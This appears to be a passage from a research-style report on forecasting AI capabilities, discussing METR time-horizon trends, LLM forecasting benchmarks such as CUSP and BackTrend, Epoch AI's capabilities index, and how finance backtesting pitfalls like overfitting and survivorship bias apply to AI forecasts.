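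This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Growth from 110 minutes to 27 hours in 19 months also works out at one doubling every five months, not every 3.6. The new 3.6-month rate presumably reflects a different period or new estimates for the older models. It shouldn't be added to the table above as if only the period had changed.

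### Exponential growth or a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani used METR's data to argue that a plateau was just as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, and its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

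That comparison gives the S-curve an advantage because the S-curve has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also chose their curve by minimizing errors in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons count most, while METR minimized errors in the horizon's logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and that they measured how well their curve fits on the same data they used to choose it.

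Later results contradict the simple S-curve. The curve reaches half its maximum at its inflection point in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours, so it should level off at around four hours. METR's 27 hours is far above that. The change of tasks can't explain the whole difference, because the older measurements had already passed four hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that a model reached a horizon of three hours at an 80% success rate in April 2026. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at a 50% success rate were four to six times as long, which would put that model's 50% horizon at 12 to 18 hours.

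Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its trained reasoning. In this model, progress looks exponential as long as a new technology takes off whenever an old one slows. They estimated that basic ability had started to slow in November 2024 and that reasoning would start to slow in June 2026. This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, so no backtest on the data available in February 2026 could have shown which was right. A year earlier, Kwa and colleagues had written that the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that nobody can tell from it when a plateau will come.

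A correct forecast of METR's horizon could still mislead someone who wants to know what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks that AI completes at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Part of that gap may come from whose time is measured, since a task that takes a contractor ten hours may take an employee only one. When METR tested its method on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times.

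### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Language models can also predict the results of AI research directly, but they may already know those results. One solution is to run new experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photos. The models then made the changes, and the researchers measured how each one affected the program's score. Half the proposals were supposed to improve the score, and half were supposed to worsen it while still looking reasonable.

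Five models then predicted the new scores from the task, the existing code and the proposed change. R² here is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the real outcomes explain, across the 269 usable results.

| Predictor | R² | Direction of change correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
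| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

The paper compares these results with chance, which would be about 50% for the direction. A tougher baseline is to predict the effect the proposer intended. The predictors weren't told the intention, but they could often work it out, since adding a useful feature looks different from removing one. This baseline would get the direction right about 74% of the time if the intention were always guessed correctly, based on the paper's figures for how often proposals had the intended effect. By that standard, Opus 5.5 shows some insight into which ideas work, while the two weakest models may show none.

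All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of 1.2. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks, with Opus 5.5's R² ranging from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on classifying dog breeds. Some of the error is probably noise, because Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

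Nobody had run these exact experiments before, so the models can't have memorized the results. But the eight tasks are old Kaggle competitions, and entrants often publish what worked. In one competition, entrants had to predict which requests for a free pizza on Reddit would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed recording whether the data included the name of the person who gave the pizza. This improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations, and Opus 5.5 had predicted 2.96. A good researcher could have predicted a large gain, since a giver's name is a strong sign that someone sent a pizza. Or Opus 5.5 might have read about it in a discussion of the competition. Repeating the study on private data would help distinguish between these explanations.

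Even a clean result would provide little evidence about forecasting AI progress in general. Each experiment ran for at most 15 minutes on a small problem, and the task was to predict the effect of one change rather than what thousands of researchers would achieve in a year.

### Predicting published advances

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions about whole fields. Its benchmark, CUSP, contains 17,429 questions based on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, 1,141 of them in AI. The main results use only advances that became public after each model's training cutoff. The researchers dated each advance by searching several databases for the earliest version of its paper, including any preprint.

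In the GPT-5.4 results, a date scores 1 if the month is exactly right, and the score falls by about 10% for each month of error.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | 49.1% | 57.0% (always answer No) |
| Which of four approaches will achieve it? | 79.2% | 25% (guess) |
| In which month will it become public? | 0.270 | 0.857 (always give the average date) |

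None of the six models beat the always-No baseline on the first type of question. CUSP concludes that models can recognize a plausible scientific approach but can't judge whether or when an advance will happen.

The way the questions were written may explain much of this failure. A language model wrote them from published papers and changed details to create versions with the answer No. One question asks whether a method will show that drugs with a particular effect on the mu opioid receptor strengthen morphine in mice without increasing certain side effects. GPT-5.4 answered No because such an exact finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. That reasoning was sensible, but it applies equally to the true and altered versions. As with the question about the body in the Detroit trash can, almost nobody would have asked this one without knowing the result. The models also did about equally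 badly on papers from before their cutoffs, which suggests that predicting the future wasn't their main difficulty.

The finding that models predict advances too late has a similar problem, because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster considers 100 possible advances and correctly believes that each is equally likely to arrive in any month of the next five years. About 12 will arrive in the first seven months, roughly the period that GPT-5.4's questions cover. If the forecaster guesses the middle of the five years for each advance, it will be about two years late on all 12, and the benchmark will leave out the other 88. The baseline that beat every model, by contrast, has an advantage because it uses the average date of the test events, which nobody could have known beforehand.

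CUSP also compares GPT-4o with people on questions about AI advances. Given the same background documents, human participants answered 73.0% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. They also did better at choosing the approach, by 67% to 40%. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. Evidence leakage may also have affected the human answers, because participants answered after many of the advances had already happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognized, but someone who had followed AI since 2024 would still know which kinds of methods had succeeded.

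### Recognizing trends before they grow

*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can identify the early signs of a trend. The researchers started with 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models. They searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for narrower ideas that were rare at first and grew quickly, such as language models that look up documents. Two of the researchers checked the candidates and kept 66 "weak signals". The AI systems received a topic's name and had to list its weak signals using only evidence from before 2024.

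The main measure, F1, combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of the reference signals it finds. The best of seven systems, DeepSeek-R1, scored 10.1%. Its ten most confident answers covered 18.5% of the signals.

The 10.1% score understates the system's performance. The prompt asked for at least ten answers, but each scored list had only 2.2 correct ones on average, so a system that found every signal and filled the remaining places with wrong answers would score about 36%. Many of the answers marked wrong were also reasonable. Two people who judged 100 of them without seeing the reference list accepted 57% and 49% as real early signals.

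Leakage should have made the task easier. Zhou and colleagues removed later papers from the search results, but for models without search they relied on an instruction in the prompt, a method Li and colleagues found unreliable. The models with search had also trained on later text, so filtering their results couldn't remove what they had learned from it. Every system was also given the topic's name, which revealed which fields would become important. Zhou and colleagues accept that a model may have learned in training how a topic developed, and they treat the scores of models without search as an upper bound. Low scores under these conditions are certainly no evidence of foresight, but the strict scoring makes it hard to tell how little foresight the models had.

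### Does skill on ordinary events carry over?

The cleanest test would give the same forecasters matched sets of ordinary questions and AI questions, but none of these studies does this. The best available evidence comes from live forecasts, and it suggests that people's skill on ordinary questions has not carried over well to AI questions. Todd compared predictions from 2025 with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

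There is less evidence about AI forecasters, but it is similar. Alexander, who considers them at least equal to top humans on traditional questions, writes that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Todd reports that OpenAI published a solution to one in September. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so this miss would be weak evidence without the other underestimates. Alexander adds that some experts don't think AI questions pose a special problem.

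The misses are also less independent than they look, because misjudging a single change in the pace of progress would make forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue all too low. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

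Metaculus instructs its bots to consider what would happen if nothing changed. This is good advice for most questions about politics, but it may harm forecasts about a benchmark whose record rises every few months. The nearest equivalent for such a benchmark is to assume that the trend continues, and the METR data shows that the forecast then depends heavily on which trend the forecaster chooses.

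Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

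## Which finance methods carry over to predicting AI capabilities

Finance's methods against overfitting assume plenty of past results. For example, Sullivan, Timmermann and White's study of Dow Jones trading rules used a hundred years of daily prices. Backtests of AI capability forecasts have perhaps six years of useful benchmark scores to draw on, and nearly all of those scores rise over time. Methods that require many separate test periods therefore mostly don't carry over, but methods that mainly require good records still work.

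*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) lists what a dated forecast should report, including the exact benchmark version and a test procedure fixed in advance. The list supports two of the verdicts below. The others are inferences from each method's assumptions, so they are easier to dispute.

| Method | Does it carry over? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Point-in-time records | Yes, but the public data rarely allow it | Costa |
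| Forecasts registered in advance | Yes | Costa |
| Embargoes | Yes, at the cost of some test data | Inference |
| Counting all trials | Yes | Inference |
| Corrections for the best of many trials | In form, but few people know the count | Inference |
| Recombining blocks of time | Mostly no | Inference |
| Risk-adjusted returns | Not without repeated bets | Inference |

The main difficulty with registering AI forecasts in advance is making sure that the benchmark still measures the same thing when they come due.

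An embargo is useful because developers release several versions of the same model. For example, Google released versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, May and June 2025, which scored 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A researcher who fitted a curve to models released through April and tested it on May and June would partly be testing it on new versions of a model already used to fit it. A three-month embargo avoids this but removes a quarter of a one-year test period.

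Counting trials is as easy for extrapolations as for trading rules, and the count grows quickly. A researcher who tries every combination of three curve shapes, four starting dates and two sets of tasks has tried 24 variants.

### What four yearly tests can show

If the researcher has six years of data and uses the first two for the first fit, walk-forward testing gives four separate one-year tests.

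If the 24 variants are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging over four years halves the effect of luck. The best of 24 random draws is about 1.98 standard deviations above the average, by the approximation introduced earlier for prompts. The winner will therefore look 1.98/2, or about one, standard deviation of a single year's result better than the average variant. If luck typically moves a variant's yearly result by 10 points, the winner will look about 10 points better than average by luck alone.

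| Independent variants tried | Best one's lead after 4 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.33 |

The leads are measured in standard deviations of a single test result. A researcher who tries 1,000 variants on 100 tests is less exposed to luck than one who tries six variants on four tests.

The table also shows why the trial count matters. A team that publishes six methods but tried 24 should subtract 0.99 from the winner's lead, not the 0.65 that applies to six. For a well-known series such as METR's time horizons, the count should arguably include every curve that other people have fitted to the same models, but nobody has kept a list of them. The amount to subtract is smaller when variants resemble one another, as real ones do. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.44 for 24 variants, but the correlation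 is usually unknown too.

A variant can also beat the baseline every year by luck. If 24 independent variants with no skill each have an even chance of beating it in any given year, there is a 79% chance that at least one beats it in all four years of a test.

Testing on more benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because a change such as the arrival of reasoning models raises many scores at once. Six benchmarks over four years give 24 results, but if errors within a year have a correlation of 0.5, these contain about as much information as seven independent results.

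### Recombining the years

The researcher can split four yearly blocks into halves in only six ways. Only one of these splits lets the researcher choose a variant using the first two years and test it on the last two, the order a real forecaster faces.

The other orders can make forecasting look too easy when the data have a trend. Suppose the longest task that AI can do takes a person 1, 2, 8 and 32 hours in four successive years. A researcher fits an exponential curve to two of the years and predicts the other two:

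| Years used for the fit | Predictions | Actual values |
|---|---|---|
| First and fourth | 3.2 and 10.1 hours | 2 and 8 hours |
| First and second | 4 and 8 hours | 8 and 32 hours |

The first fit does well because it only interpolates between known points. The second is wrong by a factor of four because it extrapolates and misses the acceleration. Daily share returns have much less of a trend, so shuffling them distorts the test less.

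Using yearly growth rates instead of levels would remove a steady trend. But growth speeds up after the second year and stays faster, so any split would still depend on which side of that change each year falls on.

### Risk without repeated bets

The Sharpe ratio accounts for how much gains vary, which makes it useful to someone who places similar bets repeatedly and could go bankrupt during a bad run. A government preparing for AI that can do a month of programming work will see that milestone arrive only once, so if the forecast is off by three years, no later forecasts of the same event can average out the error.

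Four results also give a very poor estimate of variation. Even if they follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the measured one. If the measured ratio of average gain to standard deviation is 1, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.8, even if the average gain were exactly right.

Costa suggests using proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, or checking how often outcomes fall within a forecast's stated range. Checking ranges suits one-off forecasts better, but it also needs more than four outcomes. If a forecaster's 80% ranges contain the outcome only half the time, at least three of four outcomes will still fall inside them 31% of the time, compared with 82% for a forecaster with accurate ranges.

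With hundreds of short-term questions about AI, a researcher could calculate a ratio per question, as for any other forecasting test. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead. They define artificial general intelligence as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It hasn't arrived, so nobody can have a track record on it. They also warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may do poorly on long, vague ones.

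### What point-in-time records would require

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but ended up auditing the data because the records didn't fit together. The audit covers 62 models and stops on 12 August 2026. To predict METR's time horizon from training computation, a researcher needs both figures for the same models:

| | Closed models (27) | Open-weight models (35) |
|---|---|---|
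| Training computation known | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon known | 26 | 0 |
| Both known | 7 | 0 |

The sample has no training computation figures for any closed model (one the public can't download) from 2026, so the gaps aren't random. The seven models with both figures are therefore a poor guide to the newest closed models, which are usually the ones people want to forecast.

A past record also needs the benchmark version to stay the same. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time-horizon test. When a horizon doubled on the old version, it rose by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one (95% interval 5.0 to 6.9), without any change in the models. Someone who joined the two series without adjusting them could mistake the change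 in test version for faster progress.

Seven models are too few for a precise conversion. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 shared models. The slope can also depend on the scale used for the scores. When Costa compared MMLU with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 using log odds and 1.98 using plain logarithms. A slope of 1 means the harder test lowers every model's score by the same amount on that scale.

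Test conditions also matter, including the prompt, tools, computing budget and grading method. Epoch AI says that benchmark administrators often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, upgraded the models that grade answers for its index, and scores rose slightly. In a history that didn't record the upgrade, the rise would look like progress.

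The audit's third problem is its dependence on one source. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%), partly because Costa originally chose the models to compare computation with capability. The total also seems to count METR twice for each of 26 models, once for the model's horizon at a 50% success rate and once at 80%. Counting each model once would give METR 26 of 45 results (58%), so a mistake in its method could still distort most of the record.

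Some organizations already keep part of the history that a backtest needs. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records when the group revised definitions in its database of models, such as the rule for labeling a model as frontier. A full point-in-time record would also preserve the old values, so that a researcher could use the database as it stood on any past date.

### Do later results change earlier scores?

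Epoch's index compares models that have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the original method. They predict the score of a model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark connect the two, so researchers can place older and newer models on one scale. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

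Because Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, a new result can change an old model's score. Epoch's *FAQ* warns that scores may "shift slightly" even for models with no new data. Readers can check this by comparing two tables. The earlier one, from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, includes models up to December 2025, and the later one includes models up to August 2026.

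| Model | Earlier table | Later table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 91.4 | 96.0 | +4.5 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro swapped places between the two tables, although the margins of error are much wider than the gap between the two models. New results may not be the only cause, because the group may also have changed its method. Ho and colleagues used a least-squares fit, while Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian one.

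The revisions barely affect the trend among leading models. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the score rose by 10.5 points a year in the earlier table and 10.0 in the later one. Part of this stability comes from Epoch fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which limits how far the scores of models with similar results can move.

Estimates for new, very hard benchmarks are less reliable. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because few models do well on them. GPT-4, for example, has a capability of 1.60 on the paper's scale. If α is 3, it should score 1.5% on a benchmark of difficulty 3.0 and 0.3% on one of difficulty 3.5. On a 100-question test, that means one or two right answers in the first case and probably none in the second, so it is hard to tell the two difficulties apart from GPT-4's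 score. Yet the difference of 0.5 equals almost a year of progress at the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year.

Corrections to a benchmark can also change its past scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports an error rate of 43% in the three easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, so Epoch rescales those results to make the highest possible score 100%. A raw score of 40% becomes 40/57, or about 70%. Anyone forecasting before Epoch knew about the errors would have had only the raw score, so a backtest that uses the corrected score relies on information that wasn't available at the time, as does one that uses Enron's restated profits.

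Ho and colleagues ran their own backtest, extending the trend from the start of September 2024, a date they deliberately chose as the worst case. The extended trend slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models. They don't say whether they refitted the scale using only results from before September 2024, and at least 17 of the benchmarks they list came out later. A strict backtest would use only scores that were public by that date, though the small revisions to leading models' scores suggest that refitting wouldn't have changed the conclusion. Their choice of data matters more, because including models from before 2023 lowers the estimated growth from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year and makes the underestimate worse.

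The paper also makes a real forecast, that capabilities will reach about 4.4 on its scale by October 2028. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score 1.81 and 2.65 on that scale, and using them to convert it to Epoch's current index gives forecast growth of about 13 points a year. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that implies a score of about 161 for June 2026, and Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5. This is encouraging, but part of the period had passed before the paper came out, and scoring the forecast in 2028 will require either the original benchmarks or a reliable conversion to the new ones.

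### Benchmarks that leave the record

In finance, survivorship bias usually makes past performance look better than it was, but benchmarks can disappear for opposite reasons. Researchers may drop a benchmark because every leading model gets a nearly perfect score, or because models make no progress and people lose interest.

Suppose ten benchmarks exist in 2022. Over the next three years, scores on four of them rise by 60 points and saturate, scores on three rise by 30 points, and scores on the other three don't rise.

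| Benchmarks still in the record | Average rise |
|---|---|
| All ten | 33 points |
| All except the saturated ones | 15 points |
| All except those with no progress | 47 points |
| Only the middle three | 30 points |

The last row is close to the truth only because the two omissions happen to cancel out. A researcher who knows that some benchmarks are missing therefore needs to find out why before they can tell whether the record overstates or understates progress.

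According to Sarma and colleagues, GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but many leading models have since scored within a few points of one another. Because the benchmark is saturated, a record of MMLU scores that began in 2023 would show almost no improvement. Epoch keeps MMLU and other old benchmarks in its index, which helps preserve the earlier part of the trend.

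Benchmarks on which models failed to improve are harder to find. Epoch AI looks for tests that are economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, so an obscure test that researchers abandoned is unlikely to qualify. Its list also keeps growing. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 new benchmarks in July, seven of which feed into the index, after nine additions the month before. New benchmarks are often designed to be hard, so their scores start low and have a lot of room to rise.

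Ho and colleagues tested how much the selection of benchmarks matters by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times. Growth stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, with a median of 0.54. This is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but benchmarks don't disappear from the record at random. Dropping every saturated benchmark, or finding and adding abandoned ones, would be a better test for survivorship bias.

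Selection also affects which scores are available. Developers can choose to publish only their best results, so Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other scores from independent leaderboards. Ho and colleagues found that models seemed only 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that leading developers report than on other benchmarks, which could be due to chance. But Epoch also takes each model's highest score across settings, such as how long it thinks before answering. If testers try more settings on newer models, those models have more chances to score high by luck.

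Finance researchers reduce survivorship bias by keeping companies in the database after they fail. AI researchers could similarly fix a list of benchmarks at the start of a test period and run new models on all of them throughout. This would require funding to continue tests even after few people are interested in the results.

### How an edge disappears

Traders can compete away the profit from a published strategy, but publishing a forecast of AI progress doesn't use up the progress and may even help the forecast come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat it as a schedule because each expected to fall behind otherwise. Forecasts of rapid AI progress can similarly attract money and researchers, while pessimistic ones can discourage investment. An accurate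 forecast is then weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the technology, since some of the accuracy may come from people acting on the forecast.

AI trends are more likely to fail because their causes change. Epoch reports that the growth rate of its index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and to training that rewards successful answers. Growth in METR's measure sped up by 40% that October. Ho and colleagues suggest that progress could slow if computing power grows more slowly, or speed up further if AI helps with AI research.

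Researchers can also see a break where there is none. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real data, they estimated that growth was 1.95 times as fast after the break, just below their threshold of 2. A forecaster who chooses a break date after seeing the data has also run another trial, usually without counting it.

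Traders can protect themselves by using strategies that fail at different times. Averaging 24 extrapolations of AI progress gives much less protection, because a fall in investment could make all of them too high at once. Sarma and colleagues expect that, if general AI is only months or a few years away, forecasting it may come to resemble quantitative finance. Many models would track computing budgets, benchmark results and hiring plans, and human analysts would adjust the forecasts. That could help forecasters notice a change sooner, but they would still have few past changes to test their models on, since Epoch's analysis of its index reports only one.
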